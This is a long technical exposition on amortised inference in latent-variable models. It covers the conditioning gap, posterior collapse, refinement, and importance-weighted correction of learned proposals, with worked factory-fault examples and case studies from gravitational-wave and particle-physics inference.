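Encoders in sequence models often receive only past observations, although future ones would also help to identify the current hidden state. Such an encoder must give the same approximate posterior for all sequences that share a past. *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the conditioning gap. This gap remains even if the variational family contains the true posterior and the encoder network is perfect.

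In the simplest example from Bayer and colleagues, the data have mean 0 and variance 1. The model is x = a·z plus noise with variance 0.1, where z also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correct value of a is √0.9, about 0.95. In the extreme case, the encoder sees no data and returns the same distribution for every x. Bayer and colleagues show that the correct a then no longer maximizes the ELBO. Finishing the calculation by hand shows that, apart from a constant, the best average ELBO for a given a is −½ · log(1 + 10a²), which is highest at a = 0. Training would therefore make x independent of z, and the model would predict a variance of 0.1 instead of 1.

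The issue affects some models that agents use for planning. Bayer and colleagues list PlaNet, a 2019 system that learns a model of its environment from images, among those whose encoders omit future observations. The gap disappears if the environment is deterministic or the current observation reveals the full state. They suspect this is why several earlier studies found little benefit from a fully informed encoder. Giving the encoder all the data improved multi-step prediction in their own tests on traffic flow, handwritten digits and the motion of aerial vehicles.

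### Posterior collapse

In the last example, the hidden variable stopped carrying any information about the data. This is called posterior collapse. The encoder returns the prior for every input, and the decoder's output does not depend on the hidden variable. *λ-VAE* (2026) also describes partial collapse, in which the encoder's output only partly reverts to the prior.

The ELBO can be rewritten to show why this happens:

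ELBO = average log-likelihood under q − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The second term penalizes every departure from the prior. If a powerful decoder can model the data without z, nothing offsets this penalty, so collapse is the best solution. Collapse can also occur because the encoder lags behind the decoder during training.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for collapse, which occurs when the noise variance the decoder assumes exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. The one-variable model above illustrates this if the encoder can see x. The average divergence from the encoder's answer to the prior is 0.35 nats when the noise variance is 0.5, 0.05 nats when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 1 or more, because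 the assumed noise then accounts for all the variation in the data. Exact inference would give the same result, so a better encoder would not help. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that collapse is not merely a failure of optimization.

The usual way to detect collapse is to measure the divergence from the encoder's output to the prior, separately for each hidden variable. A value of zero on every input means collapse, but a large value does not rule it out. As Premkumar and Lucioni point out, the average divergence is the sum of the information that z carries about x and the divergence from the encoder's average output to the prior. If a factory network's output were 0.60 on every shift, it would diverge from the prior of 1% by 2.09 nats but carry no information about x.

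It is therefore better to compare the encoder's outputs across different inputs. For a Gaussian encoder, this means comparing both the mean and the variance. *RST* (2026) notes that a constant variance alone is not collapse, since the mean may still change with the input.

Developers have tried giving the divergence term less weight, matching the encoder's average output to the prior, and using richer families for q. *λ-VAE* argues that these remedies change the whole training objective without a unified explanation of the cause. If the assumed noise is too large, the direct remedy is to lower it, which a person can do in a readable model.

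### Refining each answer at run time

Semi-amortized inference starts from the network's estimate and improves it for each data point by gradient steps on the ELBO. In the factory, steps of size 1 on the log-odds of a fault lower the estimated probability from 0.60 to 0.475, 0.377, 0.314, 0.273 and 0.245. The machine stops if the estimate is above 0.25, so it stops if the program takes four steps but keeps running if it takes five. Anyone predicting the action therefore needs to know the number of steps, but each step brings the estimate closer to the model's posterior of 0.154. If someone corrects a probability in the model, the steps move the estimate towards the new posterior even if the network isn't retrained.

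In *ELPAC* (2026), a model of disease progression, fifty steps per patient raised the correlation between estimated and true disease stage by 13.0% on synthetic patients. On real patients, they raised the correlation between estimated severity and a cognitive test score by 13.6%. The results for disease subtype, which the program computes by going through all the options, stayed stable.

Developers can also refine the encoder's answers during training. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest scheme, which trains the encoder on its own unrefined answers and the decoder on the refined ones, so that the encoder's mistakes affect the decoder less. Other versions train through the refinement steps, and Pollastro and colleagues note that these versions need more memory and computation as the number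 of steps grows.

Refinement reduces only the amortization gap. An approximation that treats two diseases as independent still does so after any number of refinement steps. Refinement also cannot undo changes that training has made to the model. In the factory model with a learned fault rate of 3.6%, the posterior is 0.60, so refinement does not change the answer.

### Building the network from the model's graph

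The approximation gap partly depends on which hidden variables the network treats as independent. Webb and colleagues have an algorithm that finds a structure for the network that is a faithful inverse of the model, meaning it assumes only independences that hold in the model.

Suppose a fault can cause vibration and overheating, and each of these has its own sensor. The three conditions are hidden and the two sensor readings are observed. The algorithm first removes the arrowheads and links any variables that share a direct effect, of which there are none here. It then processes the hidden variables one at a time:

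1. The fault is linked to vibration and overheating, so these become the inputs of the fault network. The algorithm links them to each other and crosses off the fault.
2. Vibration is now linked to overheating and the vibration sensor, which become its inputs. The algorithm links these two and crosses off vibration.
3. Overheating is now linked to both sensors, which become its inputs.

At run time the networks work in the opposite order, estimating overheating first, then vibration, then the fault. Reversing the arrows would have meant estimating overheating from the heat sensor alone. That would leave out the vibration reading, which makes a fault more likely and therefore overheating too.

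A network that connects every variable to all earlier ones would also be faithful, but would need nine inputs in total instead of six. Webb and colleagues prove that removing any connection from their structure would make it unfaithful. The algorithm takes little computation compared with training, and in their experiments the resulting networks performed better than those built with the existing shortcuts.

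Splitting the encoder into factors makes the overall structure of the inference readable. A person can see that the fault network uses only vibration and overheating, and can confirm from the model that nothing else is relevant once those are known. If both are yes-or-no variables, there are four input combinations, and the person can check the network's output for each against Bayes' rule. But each factor is still a neural network, and one that takes continuous sensor readings has too many possible inputs to check this way. The family of distributions it can output may also be too simple, for example if it allows only one peak where the posterior has two.

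*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) trains a separate network for each group of parameters that the analyst selects. Each network receives only the group's Markov blanket, the variables in the graph that, once known, make the rest of the model irrelevant to the group, so the network remains valid after a correction elsewhere in the model.

Both methods give the most readable results when the graph has few connections. In QMR-DT, the network for the first disease that Webb and colleagues' algorithm processed would need to take as input all of that disease's findings and every other disease that can cause any of them.

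## Correcting a learned proposal with importance weights

A better network or a few refinement steps can bring an approximate posterior closer to the model's, but the user still receives the network's answer and cannot see how much error remains. With importance sampling, the network only proposes hidden states, and the generative model determines the weight of each one.

### Weighing each draw against the model

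The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n hidden states from the network's distribution q(z | x).
2. Give each draw the importance weight w = p(x, z) / q(z | x).
3. Average the weights. The average is an estimate of the evidence p(x).
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The estimated probability of a fault, for example, is the total normalized weight of the draws that contain a fault.

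In the factory, the alarm has sounded and the network reports a fault with probability 0.60, although the model's posterior is 0.154. The two possible weights are:

w(fault) = 0.0090 / 0.60 = 0.015

w(no fault) = 0.0495 / 0.40 = 0.124

The network proposes faults too often, so each draw with a fault gets about an eighth of the weight of a draw without one. Suppose that six of ten draws contain a fault, matching the network's probabilities. The weights add up to 0.585, and their average, 0.0585, is exactly the evidence. The six draws with a fault contribute 0.090 of the 0.585, so the posterior probability of a fault is 0.154.

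The correction works for any network because q cancels. The average weight over all possible draws is:

Σ q(z | x) · p(x, z) / q(z | x) = Σ p(x, z) = p(x)

The estimate of the evidence is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated runs. The posterior estimate is a ratio of two such estimates, so it has a small bias in a finite run but converges to the model's posterior as the number of draws grows.

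Both results require q to cover the posterior, meaning it must give some probability to every state that is possible given the data. If the network gave faults zero probability, no draw would contain a fault, the evidence estimate would converge to 0.0495, and more draws would not recover the missing 0.0090. A similar failure can occur when the network gives part of the posterior so little probability that no draw lands there. The next section discusses this problem.

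When q covers the posterior, we can know that the weighted answer converges to the correct one as the number of draws grows, even without understanding the network. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) use a network that receives a description of the model as well as the data. They extended it to a new kind of likelihood in two ways, by training a small added part or by retraining the whole network. The direct answers had average errors of 0.059 and 0.046, measured as a distance from long MCMC runs. After 4,096 weighted draws, both had an error of 0.030.

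The correction also accounts for changes to the model. After the physician corrected the cough model, the old network still returned 16.0% for disease B. If the program weights that network's draws using the corrected model, the answer converges to the right value of 7.2%. The program has to compute p(x, z) and q(z | x) for every draw, and q(z | x) has to be the probability with which the program made that draw. Anyone with those two values can check the weight by dividing p(x, z) by q(z | x).

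The result of a finite run still depends on the network. The factory machine stops if the estimated probability of a fault exceeds 0.25, which happens when more than 73% of the draws are faults. The chance of this is 17% with ten draws and 0.2% with 100. As with refinement steps, predicting the action requires knowing how many draws the program takes.

### How many draws really count

Unequal weights waste draws. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted draws would be about as informative:

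n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single draw dominates. For the ten factory draws it is 5.5, so the sample efficiency is 55%. If the old network in the cough example matches the old model exactly, its efficiency under the corrected model is 94%, because the physician's change affects only the rarer disease.

Importance sampling can become very inefficient when the proposal ignores dependencies between hidden variables. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, describe an example from the kind of readable network used in medical diagnosis. One condition always causes another, which has no other cause, so a patient has both or neither. Each has a posterior probability of 0.001. A proposal network that samples them independently produces the pair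 about once in a million draws, when it should appear once in a thousand, so the pair gets a weight of about 1,000. If the pair appears once in the first thousand draws, that draw counts for about as much as all the others together.

One remedy is to propose each variable given the ones already drawn, but this requires running the network once per variable. Douglas and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, running the network only once per patient. They then drew each variable from the network's output with probability 0.25 and from the model's own conditional distribution otherwise. The correlation with the reference posterior probabilities exceeded 95% after 250,000 draws, compared with 92% after two million draws from the model alone.

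Mixing the prior into the proposal can also ensure coverage. If a program draws a tenth of its samples from the prior regardless of the network's output, the proposal density q is at least a tenth of the prior density everywhere, so no weight can exceed ten times the likelihood. Efficiency may still be low, because the prior may rarely produce states that fit the data.

#### The Pareto k-hat diagnostic

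The effective sample size summarizes the weights drawn so far, while Pareto k-hat measures how quickly large weights become rare. K-hat is the estimated shape parameter k of a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, fitted to the largest weights. In the far tail, the probability of a weight above w falls roughly as w^(−1/k). If k is 0.3, weights above twice a given size are about a tenth as common as weights above that size. If k is 0.7, they are more than a third as common, so a later draw can easily outweigh many earlier ones.

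The weights have finite variance only if k is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if k is below 1. By convention, analysts distrust the estimates when k-hat exceeds 0.7, because a stable answer may then take an impractical number of draws.

Ko and Domke computed both diagnostics after 500 million draws per task. On 48 data-scarce tasks, each with 16 unknowns and one observation, their network had a mean efficiency of 47%, yet k-hat exceeded 0.7 on a quarter of the tasks. On average, the heaviest draw held 0.07% of the total weight, the same as 365,000 average draws. Variational inference, which fitted a separate Gaussian approximation to each task, had almost the same efficiency, 48%, but its k-hat exceeded 0.7 on about half of the tasks, a difference that efficiency alone would not have revealed.

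The difference probably comes from training, since variational inference tends to produce answers that are too narrow. Ko and Domke trained their network on simulated pairs of hidden states and data to give high probability to the state that had produced the data. This minimizes the divergence from the posterior to q, whereas variational inference minimizes the divergence from q to the posterior. It heavily penalizes a network that gives a possible state almost no probability, so the resulting proposals tend to be too broad. The weights can correct this, although some draws are wasted.

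Weighting improved some results but worsened others. On tasks with 24 or 32 unknowns, more than the 16 in training, weighting with 50,000 draws cut the average error in the posterior mean from 0.134 to 0.068 but raised the error in the covariances from 0.234 to 0.323. There were only six runs, and their errors varied widely. Ko and Domke also warn that good diagnostics in a finite run do not guarantee that the weights have finite variance.

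### The same correction in other samplers

Metropolis-Hastings, a common form of MCMC, can also use a network's proposals. From the current state z, the network proposes a new state z′, and the program moves there with probability min(1, w(z′) / w(z)). Otherwise it stays at z. In the factory example, when the walk is at "no fault", the network proposes "fault" 60% of the time and the program accepts 12% of these proposals, so the walk moves on 7.3% of steps. When the walk is at "fault", it moves back on 40% of steps. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walk spends 15.4% of its time at "fault", which is again the model's posterior probability of a fault.

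Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights step by step to data that arrive over time. The program keeps a large set of possible histories. At each step it:

1. extends every history with a state that the network proposes;
2. multiplies the history's weight by the model's probability of the new state and observation, divided by the network's probability of the new state;
3. when the weights become very unequal, copies heavy histories and drops light ones.

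For persistent faults, importance weights can correct a network that sees only the current alarm and so gives the same answer whether or not the alarm also sounded on the previous shift. Suppose the network always proposes a fault with probability 0.60. If a sampled history already contains a fault, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the fault continuing and the alarm sounding, so the program multiplies the weight by 0.81 / 0.60 = 1.35 when it samples a continuing fault. If the history has no fault, sampling a new one multiplies the weight by only 0.015. With enough histories, the estimated probability of a current fault converges to 0.76 if the alarm sounded on both shifts and to 0.17 if it sounded only on the second.

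### Black-hole mergers

The most thorough test of this method on real data has been in gravitational-wave astronomy. When two black holes merge, they send out ripples in spacetime that the LIGO and Virgo detectors record. The generative model calculates a waveform from the pair's masses, spins, position and other properties, and combines it with a description of the detector noise. The model has 15 unknowns, and each likelihood evaluation requires a waveform simulation.

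In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) added importance weights to DINGO, an inference network trained on simulated signals, and called the combination DINGO-IS. The network often just returned the prior for one unknown, the phase of the wave. So they used the network to propose only the other 14 values, and used the likelihood to draw the phase from a grid of 5,001 points.

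They first checked the results for two mergers against long MCMC runs. For the harder one, GW151012, weighting reduced the largest discrepancy in any single unknown from 0.053 to 0.0022 nats, close to the 0.002 threshold below which astronomers treat two posteriors as indistinguishable.

A proposal that misses part of the posterior makes the evidence estimate too low, so the estimate needed a separate check. DINGO-IS gave a log evidence of −16412.88 ± 0.01. A standard nested sampler, which also estimates the evidence, gave −16412.73 ± 0.09. Dax and colleagues then fitted a new proposal to the nested sampler's output, weighted its draws in the same way and obtained −16412.89 ± 0.01. They note that this test is not fully independent, but it makes a serious gap in DINGO's coverage less likely.

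The main study analyzed 42 mergers, with 100,000 draws for each. Median efficiency was 10.9% with the waveform model IMRPhenomXPHM and 4.4% with a slower one, SEOBNRv4PHM. Even a good proposal can have low overall efficiency when there are many unknowns, because the efficiencies of independent unknowns multiply. Fifteen unknowns with an efficiency of 86% each would give about 10% overall. The standard error of the log evidence is √((1 − ε) / (nε)), where ε is the efficiency and n is the number of draws, so 100,000 draws at 10.9% give an error of 0.009. An analysis took less than an hour with the first model and about ten hours with the second. Standard samplers would need several months per merger with the second model.

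Some inputs had much lower efficiency, and Dax and colleagues looked for the reasons.

| Input | Efficiency | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| GW191204_110529 | 4.2% and 0.3% | Mass near the lower edge of the training range |
| GW200129_065458 | 0.1% and 0.4% | A detector glitch, and possibly a motion of the orbit that neither waveform model describes well |
| GW200322_091133 | 0.0% and 0.1% | Mass near the lower edge; possibly noise with no merger at all |
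| Detector glitch without a signal | about 0.001% | Nothing like it in training |
| Data constructed to mislead the network | about 0.01% | Noise altered to imitate a known merger |

In the first three rows, the second figure is for the slower waveform model.

The effective sample size is always at least 1, so with 100,000 draws the efficiency is at least 0.001%. If the test on the glitch used as many draws as the main study, its efficiency was the lowest possible, and a single draw held nearly all the weight.

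For the last row, Dax and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it over 400 steps until the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914, the first merger ever detected. The adjusted data looked different from the real recording. This test used a simpler network, which had an efficiency of 1.48% on the real recording and 0.006% on the adjusted data. The model gave the adjusted data very little probability under the proposed masses and positions, so the problem was visible in the weights but not in the network's output.

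Low efficiency shows that a proposal and a posterior disagree, but not why. One merger had an efficiency of 15.2% with the faster waveform model and 0.2% with the slower one, although the two log evidences differed by only about 0.1. Both models fitted the data about equally well, so the low efficiency is more likely due to the proposal from the slower model's network than to the data. For GW200129_065458, efficiency kept falling towards zero with more draws because draws with huge weights continued to appear. Dax and colleagues recommend plotting the evidence estimate against the number of draws in such cases, since sudden jumps show that the estimate has not settled.

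### What low efficiency costs

An answer can still be usable when efficiency is low. Iwaya, Raymond and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars*, trained a network on neutron-star mergers and tested the correction on the simulated signal, out of 1,024, for which the network's posterior for the mass was worst. Efficiency was only about 0.2%, but a million draws still gave roughly 2,000 effective draws. Weighting reduced the divergence from a nested sampler's posterior for the mass from 0.355 to 0.0105 bits, about the level of a typical uncorrected signal in the same study. The network produced the draws within 80 seconds, and weighting them took about 12 hours of processor time.

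*BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) uses the working rule that an efficiency of 1% or more is good. At 1%, a program needs 100 draws for each effective one, which is still faster than classical sampling. Far below 1%, the speed advantage starts to disappear. The rule is therefore about computing time, and an efficiency of 2% is not enough by itself to establish that an answer is correct.

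BilbyFlow met the target on 29 of 38 real mergers, with a median efficiency of 7% and a minimum of 0.11%. Obtaining 10,000 effective draws took between 3 minutes and 35 hours on 16 processor cores. On simulated signals in ideal noise, the median efficiency was only 1.49%. Pinchbeck and colleagues suspect that the real mergers did better because detectors mostly pick up the kinds of signal the network handles well. They propose briefly retraining the network on individual mergers with low efficiency, which they note would change the efficiency but not the correctness of the final draws.

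"Correct" here means correct according to the model. Pinchbeck and colleagues also added simulated signals to real detector recordings, which contain disturbances that their noise model leaves out. The weighted posteriors were slightly overconfident in the tails, although efficiency was about the same as in ideal noise. The evidence is limited because these runs averaged only 15 effective draws each. Still, one would expect this result, because the weights compare the network with the noise model and cannot show that the noise model is wrong.

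The method also works outside gravitational-wave research. *Simulation-based inference with neural posterior estimation applied to X-ray spectral fitting* (Barret and Dupourqué, 2025) applies it to X-ray spectra, including real observations from several telescopes, and reports weighted posteriors statistically indistinguishable from those of nested sampling. To save time, Barret and Dupourqué also trained a network to approximate the likelihood in the weights. The correction is then only as accurate as that network, as a later section discusses.

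### Proposals for a particle simulator

The hidden variables can also be the random choices that a large program makes while it runs. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model*, Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues used Sherpa, a simulator of particle collisions, to study the decay of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron. Sherpa and its detector model come to about a million lines of C++. They make random choices about how the tau decays and where the products go, then produce a simulated detector reading. The physicists wanted to infer those choices from a reading.

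They built a system called PyProb that intercepts every request for a random number, which turns the existing simulator into a probabilistic program with little change to its code. They then used a method called inference compilation:

1. Run the simulator forwards many times and record every random choice along with the final detector reading.
2. Train a network to predict each choice from the reading and the choices before it.
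3. For an observed reading, run the simulator again, but let the network propose the value of each choice.
4. Weight each finished run by the probability of the observed reading given that run, multiplied by p / q for every choice along the way.

The last step multiplies many ratios, so small errors in the network can compound into very unequal weights. A choice that is irrelevant to the reading doesn't make the weights more unequal if the network proposes it from the simulator's own distribution, because its ratio is then 1.

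Baydin and colleagues found over 25,000 hidden variables in the simulator, and their network had 143 million parameters. Inference with the network took 30 minutes, compared with 115 hours for a Metropolis-Hastings walk, and the two methods gave similar posteriors. The walk was slow because its states stayed correlated for around 100,000 steps, whereas the network's draws were independent and could be generated in parallel.

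Each weighted sample is a complete run of the simulator. A physicist can look up which decay occurred, what momentum the tau had and how much energy each product carried, and can trace every random choice to the place in the code that made it. Although the simulator has over 25,000 hidden variables, a diagram of the 250 most frequent sequences of choices includes only 60 places in the code. The network's 143 million parameters are unreadable, but they affect only which runs the program tries and how many it needs.

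In one test, the true event was a rare decay into three kaons and a neutrino. The network ranked this decay first, partly because rare decays were overrepresented in its training. Weighting then gave the decay a very low probability, in agreement with the Metropolis-Hastings result, because it is so rare under Sherpa's prior. The correction brought the answer closer to the model's but further from the truth. A physicist who finds that result implausible can look up and dispute the frequency that Sherpa assigns to the decay.

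## When importance weights look good and the answer is wrong

Suppose the network in the factory never proposes a fault. Every draw is then "no fault" and has a weight of 0.0495 / 1 = 0.0495. Because the weights are equal, sample efficiency is 100%, the best possible score. But the weighted probability of a fault is 0 instead of 0.154, and the evidence estimate is too low by exactly that fraction, about 15%, because it leaves out the fault state's contribution.

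The machine keeps running after an alarm, which happens to be the right action. If an engineer raises the fault rate in the model from 1% to 5%, the true posterior probability of a fault after an alarm becomes 0.486, so the machine should stop. But the program still draws only "no fault", reports a fault probability of 0 and lets the machine run. A change in the model affects the answer through the weights only for states that the network proposes.

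### High efficiency with most of the probability missing

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, produced the same failure on a larger problem, a distribution over 16 unknowns with eight well-separated clusters, or modes. A sampler built to reproduce one cluster exactly and ignore the rest had an efficiency of 98% to nearly 100% in different runs, although it missed 87% of the probability. Trained networks that covered two of the eight clusters had efficiencies of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87%. Xu trained each network for a single target, so the networks were not amortized, but importance weights work the same way in both cases.

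If q equals the posterior restricted to some region, then p(x, z) / q(z | x) is the same for every draw, so efficiency is 100% however little of the posterior the region contains. If q only matches the restricted posterior to within about 5% throughout the region, the long-run efficiency is still at least 82%, whether the region holds 99% of the posterior or 1%. Pareto k-hat has the same weakness because it uses the same weights.

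A separate estimate of the evidence can reveal that the proposal misses a region. Xu proves that the average weight converges to the true evidence multiplied by the share of the posterior that the proposal covers. In the factory, that limit is 0.0585 × 0.846 = 0.0495. But comparing the average weight with the separate estimate cannot detect a proposal that covers every region in the wrong proportions, as the factory network does when it outputs 0.60.

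| Proposed probability of a fault | Sample efficiency | Long-run evidence estimate | Weighted probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0495 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 55% | 0.0585 | 0.154 |

Xu tested this on twelve samplers. All of them reached every cluster, but some put up to 64% of the probability in the wrong place. The evidence comparison indicated that nothing was missing in all twelve cases, while efficiency fell as low as 1%.

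Given enough draws, the weights correct for a network that samples regions in the wrong proportions. Regions the network misses are a worse problem for anyone who uses the weighted answer. Detecting them through the evidence requires a second method that does not miss the same regions, and that method may take long enough to cancel the time the network saves.

### Searching for what the proposal missed

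Xu's alternative is to look for the clusters directly:

1. Start an optimizer from many random points and let each run climb to a peak of the joint probability.
2. Estimate the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, as if the peak were Gaussian.
3. Draw from the sampler, assign each draw to the nearest peak, and add up the shortfalls.

The search needs no posterior samples and no estimate of the evidence. On two of the three test problems, it estimated the missing probability to within about 0.001 on average, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. The abstract gives this accuracy for all three problems, but the detailed results show an average error of 0.018 on the third with that much computation. Reducing that error to 0.0001 took 10.4% of the training computation. The search also needs more computation as the number of unknowns grows, and Xu extrapolates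 that it would take as long as training at around 700 unknowns. The search needs curvature, so it does not work for discrete variables such as diseases or faults.

A warning test compares the full search with one that uses a quarter of the starting points. If the larger search finds many more peaks, the list is probably incomplete. The test also checks how much of the probability lies in peaks that only one run reached. In 60 trials, 16 results passed the test, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. But a peak that both searches miss has no effect on the comparison. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a certain peak, all 1,024 runs will miss it 36% of the time, even if the peak holds most of the probability.

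The method did worse on a physical problem, a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. At low temperatures, one arrangement held all the probability, so there were no other important arrangements for a sampler to miss. At higher temperatures, several arrangements shared the probability, but a search from 500 starting points often found only a few percent of it. Xu found no temperature at which the check was both useful and reliable.

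A better search cannot remove this limit entirely, because no finite number of evaluations can guarantee that the search has missed nothing. Suppose an algorithm evaluates the joint probability and its derivatives at finitely many points, with finite precision. Xu proves that one could add a peak far from all of those points without changing any value the algorithm computes. The algorithm would return the same answer even if the new peak held nearly all the probability.

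#### What a reader of the model can add

The proof covers algorithms that can only evaluate the model at selected points, but a person who can read the model may know more. In the factory, a fault has a prior probability of 0.01, and no likelihood can exceed 1. The missing state can therefore add at most 0.01 to the evidence, and the posterior probability of a fault is at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.168. This is below the shutdown threshold of 0.25, so an inspector can confirm the action even though no draw contains a fault. With a fault rate of 5%, the same bound is 0.51, which is above the threshold, so the inspector should not rely on the reported 0.

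Symmetry can also help reveal a missed peak. If an observation depends on z only through z², and the prior is symmetric about zero, every posterior peak at a positive z has an equal one at −z. A reader can see this in the formula and check that the draws include both signs.

Such arguments get weaker as models grow. In a medical network with dozens of findings, the evidence is a tiny number, and the disease combinations that no draw has reached usually have far more prior probability than that, which makes the bound useless.

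### Why the training objective matters

Training can minimize either the reverse divergence, from the proposal to the posterior, or the forward divergence, from the posterior to the proposal. Of the two factory proposals, the one with the lower reverse divergence has the higher forward divergence.

| Proposed probability of a fault | Reverse divergence (nats) | Forward divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
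| 0 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 0.60 | 0.517 | 0.425 |

The reverse divergence favours the proposal that never suggests a fault, even though importance weights can correct only the proposal that does. It averages over draws from the proposal, so a state that is never drawn contributes nothing. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) points out that such a state also contributes no gradient, so training has no signal to bring it back. According to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), common remedies are to start with a flattened version of the target or to add training examples from short MCMC runs that begin near different peaks.

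The forward divergence averages over the posterior, so it is infinite if the proposal gives zero probability to a possible state. Dax and colleagues trained DINGO to minimize this divergence on simulated data and expected its proposals to always cover the whole posterior.

#### Finite training

That expectation relies on the exact divergence, but training uses a finite set of simulations. In the factory model, a fault and an alarm occur together on 0.9% of shifts, so a training set of 100 simulated shifts has a 40% chance of including none of them. A network that perfectly fitted a set with no such shifts would give faults zero probability after an alarm, and the infinite penalty would never appear in its training loss.

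Larger training sets make such gaps rarer, but a network with a small divergence can still have one. Suppose a disease has a posterior probability of 0.1%, and the network proposes it once in a billion draws but is otherwise accurate. The forward divergence is only 0.013 nats. *TMPO* (2026) gives a general guarantee that no state's proposed probability can differ from its posterior probability by more than the square root of half the divergence. Here that limit is 8 percentage points, which would allow even a proposed probability of zero for the disease. Many networks give every state some probability, so they meet the formal coverage condition even when no realistic number of draws would reach the disease.

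*Learning the Universe* (2026), which infers the initial conditions of the universe, contradicts the usual account. It states that forward training tends to collapse onto the most probable regions and that reverse training encourages full coverage. The definitions of the divergences do not support this as a general rule. The claim may reflect the difficulty of training on very many unknowns, where the exact objective is a poor guide to what a network learns.

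#### Unfamiliar data

Forward training minimizes the average divergence over simulated data, so it does not constrain the network's output on data unlike the simulations. In *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology*, Biekötter, Dashko and Radchenko (2026) trained networks on simulated data from LISA, a planned space-based gravitational-wave detector. Networks trained with fixed noise levels failed when the noise differed from those levels by only 1–2%.

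Low efficiency often reveals such failures, as it did when DINGO analyzed a detector glitch. Dax and colleagues go further and write that importance sampling guarantees robust results because failures have low efficiency. Xu's proof contradicts this. On unfamiliar data, a network might propose samples from only one of two separate regions but fit that region well, and efficiency would then be high.

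### Mixing in broader proposals

A defensive mixture takes some of its draws from a broader distribution in case the network has missed something. The program uses the density of the whole mixture to compute every draw's weight. Suppose 90% of the factory draws come from the network that never proposes a fault, and 10% come from a distribution that gives "fault" and "no fault" equal probability. The mixture then proposes a fault with probability 0.05, and the weighted estimate converges to 0.154. Efficiency falls from 100% to 81%, although the answer is now correct.

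The choice of the broad distribution matters. If the 10% came from the model's prior, the mixture would propose a fault with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A run of 100 draws would then have a 90% chance of containing no faults, in which case the program reports a probability of 0 and an efficiency of 100%. If exactly one fault appears, its weight of 9 exceeds the combined weight of all the other draws, so the reported probability is 0.65 and the machine stops. Mixing in the prior limits the weights, but 100 draws are still too few.

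Biekötter and colleagues used a mixture with three parts:

- 60% of the draws came from the trained network.
- 30% came from a widened version of it. The network turns Gaussian noise into proposals, and the widened version starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.
- 10% came from a uniform distribution over the region that the prior allows.

Biekötter and colleagues drew 100,000 proposals for each simulated signal, and weighting them took about 26 hours of processor time. In one case with a strong signal, the posterior for three particle-physics parameters was a very thin strip. The network's strip was about twice as thick as the correct one, so its efficiency was only 5.8%, but the weights could correct the error. As they note, a proposal that is too wide only lowers efficiency, whereas one that is too narrow can leave out parts of the posterior that weighting cannot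 recover.

The uniform part probably gave little protection for this signal. Biekötter and colleagues estimate that draws from the allowed region alone would have an efficiency of around 0.001%, so the 10,000 uniform draws would amount to about a tenth of one effective draw. If the network had missed a similarly thin strip elsewhere, the uniform draws would probably have missed it too. For a weak signal, the same number would amount to about 1,000 effective draws.

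A learned proposal can also cover regions that a classical sampler handles badly. When Biekötter and colleagues added the speed of expanding bubble walls in the early universe as an unknown, the posterior had two separate branches, one below the speed of sound and one above it. The network and MCMC both found the two branches, but MCMC gave the slower one more probability than the weighted network did. Biekötter and colleagues attribute the difference to MCMC, because its walkers rarely moved between branches, but an inspector who treated the MCMC run as exact would have attributed it to the network.

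### How many draws are enough

Even a proposal that covers the whole posterior may need an impractical number of draws. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that roughly e^D draws are needed, where D is the forward divergence. With far fewer, the evidence estimate is likely to be inaccurate. The result requires the log weights to stay fairly close to their average under the posterior, which is common in large systems.

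The exponential matters because the divergences of independent unknowns add up. Suppose a plant has many independent machines, all their alarms have sounded, and the network reports a fault probability of 0.60 for each. Each machine then contributes 0.425 nats to the total divergence.

| Machines | Forward divergence (nats) | Draws needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 70 |
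| 20 | 8.49 | 4,900 |
| 40 | 16.98 | 24 million |

Calculated from the variance of the weights, the number of draws needed for 40 machines would be about 31 billion. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance is very sensitive to rare, large weights, whereas the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. The gap between the two calculations has no upper limit.

The simple rule fails for the mixture that proposes a fault once in a thousand draws. Its forward divergence is 0.63 nats, so by the rule two draws are enough. The condition on the weights does not hold here, because a fault has a far larger weight than "no fault". Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate rule for the probability of one particular event, which uses the divergence from the posterior given that event to the proposal. For a fault, it gives 1,000 draws, which contain one fault on average. Getting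 the fault probability to within about 10% would take around 100,000 draws.

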